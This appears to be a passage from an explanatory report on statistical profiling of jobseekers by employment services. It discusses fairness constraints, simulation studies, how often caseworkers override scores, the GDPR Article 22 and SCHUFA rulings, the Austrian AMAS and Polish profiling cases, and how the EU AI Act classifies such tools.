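In every row of the table, the gap between women and men was wider with a constrained score than with the ordinary one. Women in these data were more likely to stay unemployed, so the ordinary score flagged them more often than men, by 11.6 percentage points. The constraints brought women's scores closer to men's, so the service underestimated women's risk and they moved down the queue. Women and men then got roughly equal numbers of places on the effective courses, both groups improved by similar amounts, and the original gap remained.

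With five times as many places, the dovish policy and the best programmes, the equal opportunity constraint raised long-term unemployment among women from 35.1 per cent under the ordinary score to 36.2 per cent, and lowered it among men from 34.2 to 33.2 per cent. This left roughly 160 more women and 180 fewer men in the simulation group in long-term unemployment.

These numbers nearly cancel out, so the constraints changed the overall long-term unemployment rate by no more than 0.1 points in any row. Zezulka and Genin state in their abstract that the constraints undermine efforts to lower the overall rate, but their results do not support this. The constraints mainly changed who benefited. A service that cares only about the overall rate therefore has no reason to object to them, but one that wants to narrow the gap between women and men should reject them.

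With the actual number of places, the differences are small. Equal opportunity widened the gap from 3.9 to 4.1 points, which amounts to about 30 women, and the paper gives no margin of error for this figure. The stronger evidence is that the difference is in the same direction in all the comparisons and grows with the number of places.

The result also depends on the service using high scores to offer support. If a high score led to a penalty, moving women down the ranking would protect them. Zezulka and Genin argue that a service should forecast how a fairness constraint will affect people's outcomes before adopting it. They do not claim that such constraints always do harm.

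A service cannot replace this forecast with a check of error rates after launch, because successful support changes those rates. If a woman is flagged, takes a course and finds work, she is counted as wrongly flagged. If the courses help women more than men, the rate of wrongly flagged women could therefore rise because the policy works. *Performativity and Prospective Fairness* (Zezulka and Genin, 2023) cites a more general proof by Mishler and Dalmasso that a model which satisfies calibration or equal error rates at training will almost certainly violate them once it affects decisions.

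### What the forecast assumes

The forecast is a weighted average. For each kind of person and each programme, the researchers multiply three numbers: the past long-term unemployment rate of such people after that programme, their share of the group, and the share of them the new policy would send to it. The sum of these products is the group's new rate. Suppose that 60 per cent of women of one kind stay unemployed without a course and 45 per cent with it. If the service raises the share it sends on the course from 10 to 40 per cent, their rate falls from 58.5 to 54 per cent.

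The most doubtful assumption is that the records contain everything that influenced both the caseworker's choice and the jobseeker's later success. Caseworkers did not assign people to courses at random, so part of the 11-point effect of computer courses could reflect whom they chose. Unusually, the Swiss data include the caseworkers' own ratings of their clients' employability. This makes the assumption more believable, but the data cannot prove it.

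The results also depend on programme effects staying the same after the service changes its policy. This is reasonable when a service gives the same places to different people, but much less so when it creates five times as many places. Graduates of computer courses may then compete for the same vacancies, so that some find jobs at the expense of others. The figures for five times as many places, which show the largest effects, are therefore the least certain.

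The remaining assumptions are easier to check or less likely to matter. The new policy must not send people to programmes that nobody like them has taken before, since there would be no past outcomes to draw on. The mix of people who become unemployed must also stay roughly the same.

Even if all these assumptions hold, the benefit of choosing the best programme is probably exaggerated. Suppose three courses would each lower a person's risk by 5 points, but the estimates come out at 2, 5 and 8. The service chooses the third and expects a reduction of 8 points, when the true reduction is 5. Zezulka and Genin use the same estimates to choose programmes and to judge the result, without accounting for the uncertainty in those estimates. With only 858 participants in vocational training in the whole sample, chance alone could move that programme's estimated average effect by about 3 points either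 way, and the estimates for individuals are even less certain.

### Giving extra weight to people with poor prospects

Zezulka and Genin still ranked people by risk before choosing a programme, and they suggest that future systems could do without the risk score altogether. Körtner and Bach (2026), in *Inequality-Averse Outcome-Based Matching*, do this with the same Swiss data. They predict how many months each person would work under each option, then choose the set of assignments that maximises

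sum over all jobseekers of μ^(1−ε) / (1−ε)

where μ is the person's predicted outcome under the assigned option and ε sets how much the service cares about inequality. When ε is 0, the formula adds up everyone's months of work and ignores who gets them. When ε is 1, the logarithm of μ replaces the fraction. At that setting, an extra month for someone who would otherwise work 5 months counts four times as much as one for someone who would work 20. At 0.5, it counts twice as much. As ε grows without limit, the rule approaches absolute priority for the worst-off.

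The formula also applies to the three invented jobseekers, whose chances of finding work are 70, 40 and 15 per cent without the course and 75, 60 and 25 per cent with it. The table shows how much the course place is worth for each.

| ε | Emma | Farid | Greta | Who gets the place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.10 | Farid |
| 0.5 | 0.06 | 0.28 | 0.23 | Farid |
| 1 | 0.07 | 0.41 | 0.51 | Greta |

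When ε is 0.75, Farid and Greta are almost level. A service that chooses a value of ε therefore has to say how much total benefit it would give up to help the person with the worst prospects.

Körtner and Bach applied the formula to 62,475 people, each of whom could be assigned to one of four programmes or to none, and kept each programme within its actual number of places. They divided the people into quarters by how many months each person was expected to work without a programme. The table gives the average gain in months of work compared with offering no programmes.

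| ε | Worst prospects | Second quarter | Third quarter | Best prospects | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.91 | 1.02 | 0.53 | 0.17 | 0.90 |
| 0.5 | 2.27 | 0.89 | 0.34 | 0.06 | 0.89 |
| 1 | 2.48 | 0.71 | 0.19 | 0.03 | 0.85 |

Raising ε from 0 to 1 increased the gain for people with the worst prospects by 30 per cent and lowered the average gain by about 6 per cent. Only 6 per cent of all jobseekers got a different assignment, most of them in the half with the poorest prospects.

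Giving priority to the people with the worst prospects did little to reduce total employment, because they also gained most from the best courses. Vocational training added 6.4 months of work for the quarter of people with the worst prospects and nothing for the quarter with the best, which is the opposite of the assumption behind the hawkish policy. But the difference may be partly an artefact. A model trained on fewer than 900 participants cannot distinguish well between them, so it predicts a similar outcome after the course for almost everyone. People who were expected to work little without the course then appear to gain a lot.

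Körtner and Bach also simulated a hypothetical programme to see when giving priority to the worst-off greatly reduces the average gain. Setting ε to 1 reduced the average gain by 2 per cent if people with poor prospects gained most, by 11 per cent if gains were unrelated to prospects, and by 23 per cent if people with good prospects gained most. A service therefore needs to know who gains most from its own programmes before it can tell how much a preference for the worst-off will reduce the average gain.

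The formula contains no term for sex or citizenship, yet it affected groups differently. At ε = 0, foreign citizens whose native language was not German, French or Italian gained 1.09 months and everyone else 0.84. At ε = 1, the gains were 1.47 and 0.64. This is less fair if the aim is equal average gains for both groups, but fairer if the aim is to reduce the existing disadvantage. Women gained about 1.04 months whatever the setting, and men's gain fell from 0.80 to 0.71. Giving priority to individuals with poor prospects therefore raised the gain considerably for these foreign citizens but hardly changed it for women, whose prospects differed less from men's.

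### Equal access to courses

*Fairness-Aware and Interpretable Policy Learning* adopts the other meaning of equality. It uses the Swiss records to design rules that give women, men, Swiss citizens and foreigners the same chance of being sent on each course. The rules are short decision trees based on age, past earnings and whether a person has a degree. Because these can act as proxies for sex and nationality, the method compares people only with others of the same sex and nationality. On past earnings, for example, a foreign woman who earned more than 40 per cent of foreign women counts the same as a Swiss man who earned more than 40 per cent of Swiss men.

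The researchers measured the link between group and course on a scale from 0, where they are unrelated, to 1, where the group determines the course. They judged each rule by the average number of months worked in the 31 months after the programme started.

| Assignment rule | Months in work | Link between group and course |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers' actual choices | 14.53 | 0.065 |
| Best estimated course for each person | 18.17 | 0.097 |
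| Computer course for everyone | 17.87 | 0 |
| Tree using sex and nationality | 17.91 | 0.459 |
| Tree without them | 17.88 | 0.266 |
| Tree adjusted for equal access | 17.88 | 0.077 |

Removing sex and nationality left more than half of the link, and the adjustment removed most of what remained with almost no loss. When the researchers counted only later months of work, the tree without sex and nationality divided the courses less equally than the tree with them. An employment service that only deletes these characteristics can therefore make access to courses less equal.

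Equal access lowered the average result only slightly, partly because the trees assigned everyone to either a computer course or vocational training, which had similar average effects. Sending everyone to a computer course did almost as well. The simulation also gave everyone a course, although only about a quarter of these people had actually taken part in a programme. If places are scarce, equal access means that some people with a greater need or a larger expected gain go without, which is why the gap between women and men persisted in Zezulka and Genin's simulation. Caseworkers had divided the programmes slightly more equally than the adjusted tree, so their low average of 14.53 months is not evidence that they treated the groups unfairly.

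Equal access is also a poor goal for some programmes. The researchers give the example of courses in the local language, which would only delay native speakers' return to work. For such a course, a fair rule would compare access among people who speak the language equally poorly.

### Whether training helps immigrants more

All the Swiss results describe the labour market of 2003, when basic computer skills were scarcer than they are now. More recent evidence comes from Flanders, where Cockx, Lechner and Bollens (*Priority to unemployed immigrants?*, 2019) studied about 60,000 people aged 21 to 55 who lost their jobs and began claiming benefits between December 2014 and June 2016. They compared people who entered one of three kinds of training within nine months with similar people who entered none, and followed both groups for 30 months.

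Vocational training of less than six months added an average of 3.4 months of work, while longer vocational training added one month. Orientation training, which helps people choose an occupation, reduced time in work by 1.4 months because it disrupted participants' job search for a long time and the later benefits did not make up for this.

The effects were larger for recent migrants who spoke little Dutch. This is partly because people who are unlikely to find a job soon lose less by spending time on a course. But the effects remained larger for these migrants after the training ended, so the courses also seem to have improved their prospects more.

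Cockx and colleagues then reassigned people to programmes without adding places. Assigning people by their estimated gains increased time in work by nearly 20 per cent. This figure presumably applies to participants, since only about 6 per cent of the sample took one of the three kinds of training. A decision tree with three levels of questions achieved a similar increase in employment but only half the reduction in unemployment. Most of its gains came from sending people over 28 who were born in eastern EU countries to vocational training, and people from other countries who spoke little Dutch to orientation training.

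In this case, maximising the total effect and prioritising a disadvantaged group would favour the same people. The case for giving unemployed immigrants priority for training is therefore stronger than it would be on the risk scores alone. It rests on the same assumption as the Swiss studies, that the records capture the reasons for caseworkers' choices. The researchers tested this assumption by looking for effects where there should be none, and dropped programmes that failed the test.

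The tree uses country of birth openly, so VDAB would have to defend it under equality law, probably as positive action. A rule based on Dutch proficiency and recent work experience might achieve much of the same effect with less legal risk, but the researchers would have to test it.

The study also excludes disabled jobseekers and people over 55, two groups that such a rule would affect and that have particular difficulty finding work. It could not evaluate Dutch courses, the programme most clearly meant for migrants, because almost everyone who took one was a foreigner with limited Dutch, and too few similar people had not taken one to allow a comparison.

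## Whether the caseworker really decides

The Swiss and Flemish simulations assume that the service applies its rule to every client. In practice caseworkers can usually depart from the model's score, as in Austria, Denmark and Sweden, and employment services often point to this when critics call a model unfair. A model's error rates are a good guide to how the service treats women or migrants if caseworkers hardly ever depart from the score, but a poor one if they catch most of the model's mistakes.

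### Two ways human review can fail

Caseworkers may accept the score by default. For example, the model might wrongly flag a nurse who has fifteen years' experience abroad but an empty local record. A caseworker could discover the mistake within minutes by asking about her career, but may simply confirm the classification on the screen if other people are waiting.

A high acceptance rate does not prove that caseworkers are deferring to the score, because caseworkers who have thought about a case and agree with the score also accept it. To tell the two apart, a service could ask caseworkers to record their own assessment before they see the score, or show the score to only half of them, chosen at random. If caseworkers who see the score put 95 per cent of clients in the computed group, and those who do not see it put 60 per cent there, the score changes the result for at least 35 clients in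 every 100.

Caseworkers may also override the score more readily for some groups than for others. Suppose that 50 people in each of two groups, A and B, will stay unemployed, and that the model misses 20 in each group. The missed rate is 40 per cent for both, so an auditor who checks only the scores finds no gap. Caseworkers then interview everyone and give priority to ten of the missed people in group A, but only two in group B. The missed rate falls to 20 per cent in group A and 36 per cent in group B. Prejudice could cause this gap, but so could a language barrier, since a caseworker learns less from someone who struggles to describe their last job.

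Caseworkers can have good reason to override the model more often in one group than in another. If the model misses more people at risk of long-term unemployment in group B because the registers lack their work histories, caseworkers who change more scores in that group are correcting the model's errors. An auditor therefore has to count the changes and compare the changed classifications with what later happened to these people.

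### How often caseworkers change the result

The clearest figures come from Poland, where a points system sorted the unemployed into three profiles until 2019. According to an article published by HIIG, a Berlin institute for research on the internet and society, the job centre collected eight items at registration, including age, gender and disability, and another 15 in a computer-based interview. One question, about the main obstacle to returning to work, had 22 fixed answers. The resulting profile determined what help a person could apply for. Profile I covered 2 per cent of the unemployed, profile II 65 per cent and profile III 33 per cent.

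*Time to Question if We Should*, by Delobelle, Scott and colleagues, reports that Polish staff could change the computed profile but accepted it in 99.4 per cent of cases, a figure taken from a 2015 report by Niklas, Sztandar-Sztanderska and Szymielewicz. Nobody can calculate an error rate for these profiles, because they did not predict anything that a service could later check. But if 15 per cent had been wrong, a low rate by the standards of the statistical models, every 1,000 cases would have included 150 mistakes. Staff changed only six profiles in every 1,000, so they could have corrected at most 4 per cent of those mistakes.

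Genuine agreement cannot explain all of this, since counsellors accepted profiles even when they knew them to be wrong. In *When a Human Says “No” to a Computer*, Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska (2022) used several methods to study the reasons. Earlier research had concentrated on the mental shortcuts that lead people to trust a machine too much. To these, the two researchers add four kinds of influence from the caseworker's surroundings: policy, the organisation, professional standards and the technology itself.

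Counsellors were under some organisational pressure to accept the computer's profile. Delobelle and colleagues point out that the Polish system recorded every override, so a manager could question a counsellor who disagreed with the computer, while accepting a wrong profile left no such record. The shortage of programme places may also have discouraged overrides. In 2011, three years before profiling began, fewer than 13 in every 100 registered unemployed people got a place on any programme, so a better profile would often not have led to one.

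The figure of 0.6 per cent includes only cases in which counsellors openly disagreed with the computer's profile. A counsellor who helped a client choose among the 22 answers could have influenced the profile before the computer calculated it, without an override appearing in the records. Counsellors may therefore have had more influence than the figure suggests, but neither managers nor clients could easily have checked it.

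Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska conclude in *Changing social citizenship through information technology* that profiling shut many unemployed people out of programmes and deprived them of a right of appeal. Clients therefore depended mainly on the counsellor's review to correct a wrong profile, but counsellors almost never used it.

In Flanders the score seems to have had much less influence. *Risk Scores for Long-Term Unemployment and the Assignment to Job Search Counseling* (Ernst, Mueller and Spinnewijn, 2024) compares three routes into counselling: selection by the algorithm, selection by counsellors, and jobseekers' own requests. The algorithm assigned only a small fraction of the people studied. Counsellors also appeared to have useful information about people's chances of finding work that was not in the risk score.

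Researchers can detect such knowledge by comparing people with the same risk score. In an invented example, counsellors select 30 of 100 people who all have a 50 per cent risk score. If 60 per cent of those 30 stay unemployed, against about 46 per cent of the other 70, the counsellors must have noticed something that the score did not reflect. Effective counselling would partly hide the difference by helping the selected people into work.

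The Flemish result fits the Swedish comparison, in which caseworkers and the model made different mistakes. If each has information that the other lacks, combining them should give better predictions than either alone. This is the best argument for keeping a human in the process, but it holds only if caseworkers depart from the score when they know better, and Polish counsellors often did not. Even if caseworkers' knowledge is useful on average, it may be less useful for some groups than for others.

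In Portugal, the risk score was meant to help counsellors decide which support to assign. Zejnilović, Lavado and colleagues (*Algorithmic Long-Term Unemployment Risk Assessment in Use*, 2020) studied how counsellors perceived and used it. Counting overrides in such a system would reveal little about the score's influence, because a counsellor can leave the score unchanged and still ignore it when assigning support.

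No study of these systems appears to report overrides separately by sex or origin. This is a serious gap, because services rely on human review to answer complaints about the treatment of these groups. In Poland, uneven overriding could have had only a limited effect. Caseworkers there changed six profiles in 1,000, so even if all six had belonged to a group making up 200 of those cases, only 3 per cent of the group would have got a different profile. Where caseworkers change one score in five, uneven overriding could easily create a larger gap between groups than the model does, or remove an existing one.

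Measuring this would not be difficult. A service needs to store the original score, the caseworker's change and the later outcome, and let an auditor link these records to data on sex and origin.

### Article 22 and the SCHUFA judgment

Whether a human really decides is also a legal question in the European Union. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. An authorising law must contain suitable safeguards for the person's rights and interests.

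For several years it was unclear whether an organisation could avoid Article 22 by having an employee sign off on the computer's result. The EU Court of Justice ruled on a related question on 7 December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA calculates the probability that a person will repay a loan and passes it to banks. It argued in effect that it only supplied a number and the bank made the decision.

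The judgment of Austria's Supreme Administrative Court, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof, reproduces the European court's reasoning at length. Article 22 applies if there is a decision, it rests solely on automated processing, and it has legal or similarly significant effects. The European court read "decision" broadly enough to include the calculation of a credit score. The second condition was met because a computer produced the score, and the third because banks drew heavily on it. According to the German court that had referred the case, a bank refused the loan in almost all cases when the score was too low. The European court concluded that the score itself was an automated decision because it played a determining role in what the bank did.

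The European court also wanted to close a loophole. If only the bank's refusal counted as the decision, an applicant could not demand an explanation of the score from SCHUFA, because SCHUFA would not have made the decision. The bank could not explain the score either, because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

By this test, the Polish profiles would probably have counted as automated decisions, since staff almost always accepted them. The Flemish score would probably not count for the many jobseekers who reached counselling by another route, but it might for the few whom the algorithm assigned. The test therefore has to be applied to each use of a model, because the same score can determine the result for one client and hardly affect it for another.

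The European court also held that when a law authorises automated decisions under Article 22, its safeguards must include measures to prevent discriminatory effects, suitable statistical methods, and a right to human intervention and to contest the decision. If a score counts as an automated decision, a state must write these protections into law to keep using it without consent, but Article 22 does not require them if a human really decides.

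### The ban on AMAS and the first two judgments

Austria's data protection authority banned AMAS on 16 August 2020, according to the Verwaltungsgerichtshof. VOL.AT gives the date as 19 August, but the court's account of the case file is the better source. The ban was due to take effect on 1 January 2021 unless AMS had a suitable legal basis by then. AMS planned to make the system compulsory for advisers on the same day.

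The authority had two main objections. It considered the employment service's statute too general, because profiling produces new information about a person and the law should mention this explicitly. It also thought AMAS could make automated decisions of the kind that Article 22 prohibits. Internal guidelines left the final decision to advisers, but nobody outside AMS could enforce them, and an adviser might sometimes rely on the score alone.

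AMS won its appeal on 18 December 2020, when the Federal Administrative Court annulled the ban. The court found that the score contained no new kind of information, since an adviser has to weigh the same facts about a client. It read Article 22 as covering only decisions made without any human intervention, and AMS's guidelines told advisers to discuss the result with the client and decide for themselves.

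The authority had warned that shorter counselling sessions would lead advisers to adopt the score routinely. The court answered that this concerned whether AMS enforced its own rules, a separate question from whether the processing was lawful. It decided the case on the rules for advisers and did not establish whether advisers followed them.

The data protection authority appealed, and the Supreme Administrative Court waited for the SCHUFA judgment before ruling on 21 December 2023. It rejected the authority's first objection, holding that counselling jobseekers is a service and involves no use of state power, so a strict Austrian rule on data processing by public authorities did not apply. It also found that the statute of the employment service (AMS) lists the data the service may use and describes the service's tasks clearly enough for jobseekers to foresee that it will assess their chances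 of work. The court accepted the use of health data because AMS processed data only on conditions that limit a person's ability to work.

The authority was more successful on Article 22. The Supreme Administrative Court held that the AMAS score is itself an automated decision if it largely determines a person's group and significantly affects that person, even if an adviser formally has the last word. Training and guidelines might show that the score is not the only factor, but it could still be the decisive one.

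The Austrian court's extension of the SCHUFA test is reasonable, because a jobseeker whose adviser confirms every score is no better protected than someone refused a loan because of an outside agency's score. This is true even though the loophole in the SCHUFA case did not exist in Austria, where AMS both calculated the score and chose the group, so a jobseeker could have asked it to explain either.

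The Supreme Administrative Court set aside the 2020 judgment and sent the case back for an oral hearing because the lower court had not established which other factors advisers considered or how much weight they gave them. It added that the employment service's statute did not authorise automated decisions. AMS's chances therefore depended largely on showing that its advisers really decided.

### The safeguards in the 2025 ruling

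On 1 September 2025 the Federal Administrative Court ruled for AMS again, this time applying the SCHUFA test. According to PPC Land, the court found that advisers were substantively involved and were "authorized or even obliged to deviate" from the score. The table lists the safeguards and the problems each leaves open.

| Safeguard | Remaining problem |
|---|---|
| Advisers interview the client before every assessment and are responsible for the result | They may still treat the score as their starting point |
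| Training covers factors outside the model, such as motivation, housing, debts and detailed qualifications | Advisers need time to ask about them |
| The software cannot overwrite an adviser's correction | This helps only if the adviser makes one |
| Advisers see an explanation of the classification and can ask an AMAS representative in their regional office to check it | They first have to doubt the score |
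| Offices monitor changes and can intervene if advisers routinely accept the score | Uneven overriding stays hidden unless offices compare groups |
| Advisers document disagreements with clients, and each office has an ombudsman for complaints | The client has to object |

These rules are better than the Polish ones in at least two ways. Clients had somewhere to complain, and AMS intended to use its records to find advisers who changed too few scores. In Poland, recording each override could only discourage counsellors from overriding. Monitoring for routine acceptance is probably the most useful item in the table, because it does not depend on an adviser or client noticing a particular mistake.

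Sources disagree about the explanations advisers received. Delobelle and colleagues, reporting on a May 2020 workshop of 37 researchers, developers, officials and others, state that AMAS gave advisers a single score with very little explanation, whereas the Dutch tool gave more detail. The court, however, found that advisers received supplementary information about each classification. AMS may have added this information later, or the two sides may disagree about how much explanation is enough.

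The ruling's main weakness is the evidence about what advisers did. The authority had cited expert reports that people tend to adopt a computer's recommendation, but the court replied that there were "no indications that the consultants would nevertheless use AMAS as a decisive factor". The natural test would have been how often advisers changed the result during the pilot, which began at the end of 2018. PPC Land's account gives no figure for this, and the records were probably gone by the time of the ruling, along with the rest of the AMAS data. The absence of indications is therefore weak evidence that advisers did not treat AMAS as decisive, especially since the system never became compulsory.

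The Polish evidence gives some reason to doubt the court's conclusion, since counsellors there could also change the result but rarely did. Austrian advisers might have behaved differently, because they had different training and instructions, and the Flemish study shows that a service can use a score without it determining most decisions. The court may have been right, but nobody tested its conclusion.

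Human review is also likely to be weakest close to the cut-offs. An adviser can recognise that a client with a score of 80 per cent has a drink problem and needs much more help than the score indicates, but cannot tell from an interview whether somebody's chance of finding work is 64 or 67 per cent. The deduction for being a woman made a difference of that size near the cut-off for group A, so advisers were least able to correct the score in the cases where a client's sex changed the result.

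AMS's aims also conflicted. Delobelle and colleagues list standardising the distribution of support, to avoid arbitrariness, among the reasons for introducing AMAS. Advisers could have achieved this by following the score, but that would have brought it closer to being an automated decision. Departing from it often would have satisfied Article 22 but lost some of the consistency AMS wanted. A service can reduce the conflict by requiring advisers to give reasons for overrides and checking whether similar clients get similar corrections.

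### Discrimination and the end of the project

The AMAS case settled questions of data protection law. Bavaria's data protection commissioner lists the 2025 ruling under Article 22 and that article's relationship to the GDPR's rules on legal bases (BayLfD 2025). The courts did not decide in any of the three judgments whether the model discriminated against women, older people or migrants. They did not have to compare error rates between groups or assess whether the weights for sex and age were justified, because the authority had banned AMAS on other grounds.

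The Supreme Administrative Court quotes a provision that requires AMS to bring disadvantaged groups as close as possible to equal opportunity and to counteract discrimination against women in the labour market. The court referred to this part of the statute only to show that it described AMS's tasks clearly enough. Another provision exempts AMS's data processing from the impact assessment that the GDPR otherwise requires for risky processing. Such an assessment could have been a chance to examine the effects on each group before the pilot began.

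After the ruling, AMS's head, Johannes Kopf, said the service now had confirmation that it had acted lawfully, and criticised those who had prejudged it. This is fair as far as data protection goes, but the judgment did not settle the complaint that AMAS treated women or older people unfairly. A jobseeker who wanted to test that complaint would have had to bring a claim under equality law.

The Federal Administrative Court did not allow an ordinary appeal, but Eurofound notes that the data protection authority could still bring an extraordinary one. There is no public sign that it did. The contents list of the Datenschutzbehörde's *Tätigkeitsbericht 2025* (2026), the authority's annual report from March 2026, includes neither the AMAS ruling nor an appeal against it. This does not rule out an appeal, because the list names only selected cases and one could still have been pending.

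AMAS no longer existed by the time of the ruling, although Eurofound also writes that the ruling supports its continued use. AMS had deleted the data and the model in autumn 2020, a few months before it first won in court. VOL.AT reports that Kopf put the value of the lost work at around 2.5 million euros and ruled out a revival. Kopf explained that too much time had passed and that today one would probably use artificial intelligence instead of the old regressions. AMS could not rely on the 2025 ruling alone for such a tool, because the court had approved AMAS on the basis of its particular safeguards and the role it gave to advisers.

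## How governments and employment services have responded

AMS deleted its model after a data protection ban. The final ruling, five years later, was in AMS's favour. Poland abolished its system by law. The Flemish service kept its model but used it differently. Denmark revised its model and later withdrew it. The European Union has since adopted general rules on artificial intelligence, which will probably cover many profiling tools, but not before December 2027.

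### Why Poland abolished profiling

Before 2014, Polish counsellors gave priority to groups named in the law, such as single parents, the long-term unemployed, and young and older people. In *What Makes an Ideal Unemployed Person?*, Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska list the criticisms of that system: it was opaque, it left a lot to the individual counsellor, practice varied across the country, and it led to creaming, in which offices give places to skilled people who are easy to place in work. The government presented a computerised questionnaire as the remedy and made it compulsory in every job centre in 2014.

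Each answer to the questionnaire carried between 0 and 8 points, and a high total meant poor prospects.

| Profile | Points | Support |
|---|---|---|
| I | 0 to 22 | Mainly job placement, other help in justified cases |
| II | 23 to 59 | Full range, including training, apprenticeships and subsidised jobs |
| III | 60 to 155 | Outsourced services and two optional programmes, all hard to get |

Civil servants wrote most of the questions, and a statistician later made small changes. Several answers had more to do with a person's attitude to the job centre than with their chance of finding work. Someone who registered mainly to get a pre-retirement benefit received 8 points. Believing that the job centre should find them work added 7, and saying that they would not have registered if they had another source of health insurance added 4. These 19 points were about a third of the total needed for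 profile III, before age, education or experience was counted.

Being a woman also added one point to the score. A woman whose other answers totalled 59 points therefore fell into profile III and lost most support, while a man with the same answers stayed in profile II. At the lower limit, the extra point helped women by moving them from profile I to profile II. It made no difference to women with any other total.

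Profile III was the most controversial part of the system. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska estimate that it may have restricted access to programmes for 300,000 to 400,000 people a year. This restriction was far harsher than the Austrian plan for group C. Profile III had one advantage, which was that people in it got free health insurance without having to look for work or risk a sanction. It may therefore have been the best result for someone who had registered only for the insurance. Jobseekers who refused profiling lost their official status as unemployed for a period, according to Kuba and Staszewska (2022) in *Profilowanie pomocy dla bezrobotnych*.

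HIIG reports that the data protection authority, the ombudsman, trade unions and civil society groups raised concerns about weak safeguards and vague limits on the data. *Profiling help for an unemployed person* describes how profiling became a routine procedure and how job centre staff felt that the narrow range of permitted support kept them from working effectively. In 2019 the Supreme Audit Office called the exclusion of people in profile III "discriminating".

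The ombudsman had already challenged the rules before the Constitutional Tribunal, complaining that jobseekers had no separate appeal against their profile and that the law let a minister decide how job centres assigned profiles. The Constitutional Tribunal's *The management of assistance intended for the unemployed* (2018), a unanimous judgment of 6 June, rejected the first complaint and upheld the second. The Polish constitution requires rules for collecting information about individuals to be set by statute, but the employment act had left them to a ministerial regulation. The Tribunal gave parliament twelve months from the judgment's publication before the provision lapsed.

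After the judgment, Poland's parliament could have kept profiling by moving the rules into the statute. Instead, it repealed them by an act of 26 April 2019, and profiling ended in June. As in Austria, the court decided the case on rules about personal data and did not rule on whether the system discriminated.

Counsellors now help clients using an individual action plan that takes account of education and experience. Kuba and Staszewska confirmed in 2022 that job centres no longer used profiling. They thought parliament might bring profiling back, because it had repealed the old rules for formal reasons. The repeal removed a legal barrier for people in profile III, but it did not itself create more course places, so counsellors must still choose who gets a place.

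### Secret and published rules

The Polish ministry refused several times to release the questionnaire and the points used to score it. An online newspaper, Dziennik Internautów, published a leaked copy of the questionnaire, and the Panoptykon Foundation, an activist group, later won a court case for access to the algorithm. The public learned about the extra point for women only because of this pressure.

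Publishing a questionnaire makes it easier to game, and HIIG reports that jobseekers already tried to influence their profile. Once the points for each answer are public, well-informed people can choose the answers that lead to the profile they want, while people who read little Polish are less likely to do so. This is a better reason to avoid asking about attitudes, which nobody can check, than to keep the points secret. A model that relies on official records is much harder to manipulate.

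Austria's AMS published its equations but not full error figures, whereas the Flemish service, VDAB, gave researchers the scores and outcomes they needed to compare errors by origin. VDAB's random forest is harder for a jobseeker to read than the Austrian equation, but VDAB's disclosure was more useful for judging fairness, because an equation alone does not show how often its results are wrong.

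### Redesign in Flanders, Denmark and the Netherlands

VDAB still predicts each person's chance of finding work within six months. When it sorts jobseekers into groups, it also considers a counsellor's evaluation and the person's need for services, according to Belga News Agency's *Less than one-fifth of Flemish unemployed have a good chance*. This gives the counsellor a chance to correct a bad score. But if migrants wait longer than others with the same needs, an auditor who sees only the final groups cannot tell whether the model or the counsellors caused the difference.

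VDAB has also introduced a dashboard that shows counsellors how much effort each person is making to find work. It was meant to make decisions fairer, less biased and more efficient. *Changing the Activation of At-Risk Jobseekers* (Zwaenepoel and Zanoni, 2025), which draws on interviews, meetings with management and documents, found that the dashboard drew counsellors' attention to particular data points and hid differences of race and class from them. Digital illiteracy took their place as a new category of vulnerability. It determined what support people got and became the main criterion for estimating their chances of finding work.

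Ana, the 53-year-old warehouse worker, might search by phoning former colleagues and visiting warehouses. If the dashboard counts only online activity, it will show her as inactive and someone who clicks through vacancies every evening as diligent. A voluntary computer course might help her, but stricter checks would punish her for a way of searching that may work well in her trade. The Danish tool ASTA had a similar weakness.

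Zwaenepoel and Zanoni's study is qualitative, so it cannot show how many people the dashboard disadvantages. Older people and recent migrants are plausibly among them. Counsellors who no longer notice a client's origin may treat clients more alike, but they may also fail to see when a client who is searching diligently can't find work because employers are prejudiced.

In Denmark, STAR stopped using its revised model in March 2022, after the national human rights institution complained about "non-Western origin" in 2020. The complaint may have contributed to that decision, but the order of events does not prove it. Municipalities could still use commercial tools such as ASTA.

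Delobelle and colleagues report that the Dutch service introduced its tool, the Work Profiler, because it could not afford personal meetings and training for everyone. The service has since revised the questionnaire but still uses the predicted risk to decide who gets an early interview. Participants in the researchers' 2020 workshop described the tool as an early assessment that does not prescribe what counsellors should do. Some wanted such systems to warn counsellors about possible discrimination. To help a counsellor decide which scores to doubt, a warning would have to be specific, such as a note that a client's work history is missing.

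### Whether the AI Act covers profiling

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, imposes duties on "high-risk" AI systems. It defines an AI system as one that infers from its input how to produce outputs such as predictions. VDAB's model fits this definition, while ordinary regression, as in AMAS, is a borderline case. The Polish questionnaire would probably fall outside the definition because officials set the points by hand, even though it excluded more people from support than any of the statistical models.

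Annex III of the EU AI Act lists the high-risk uses. Point 4(a) covers systems "for the recruitment or selection of natural persons". The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) apply this to software that ranks an employment agency's clients for particular vacancies. A model that predicts long-term unemployment doesn't assess people for a particular employer or vacancy, so it probably doesn't fall under this point. Point 4(b) concerns people who already have a working relationship. The heading above both points refers to employment in general, but only the uses listed under it count as high-risk.

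Point 5(a) fits better. It covers systems that public authorities use to "evaluate the eligibility of natural persons for essential public assistance benefits and services", or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. The draft guidelines include "employment and training services" among these, which would cover counselling and courses.

The draft guidelines suggest that a profiling system can be high-risk even if every registered jobseeker is eligible for counselling and the score only determines who gets it first. Their examples of high-risk systems include one that distributes scarce home-care hours among people who are already eligible and one that ranks applications for unemployment support when resources are limited. A system that only identifies people who need preventive healthcare is not high-risk, provided that nobody uses its results to prioritise or exclude anyone.

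| Use of the tool | Point 4(a) | Point 5(a) |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking candidates for a vacancy | Yes | Probably not |
| Limiting a person's access to programmes, as planned in Austria | Probably not | Very likely |
| Deciding whom to contact first, as in Flanders | Probably not | Likely |
| Advising counsellors without setting priorities | Probably not | Uncertain |

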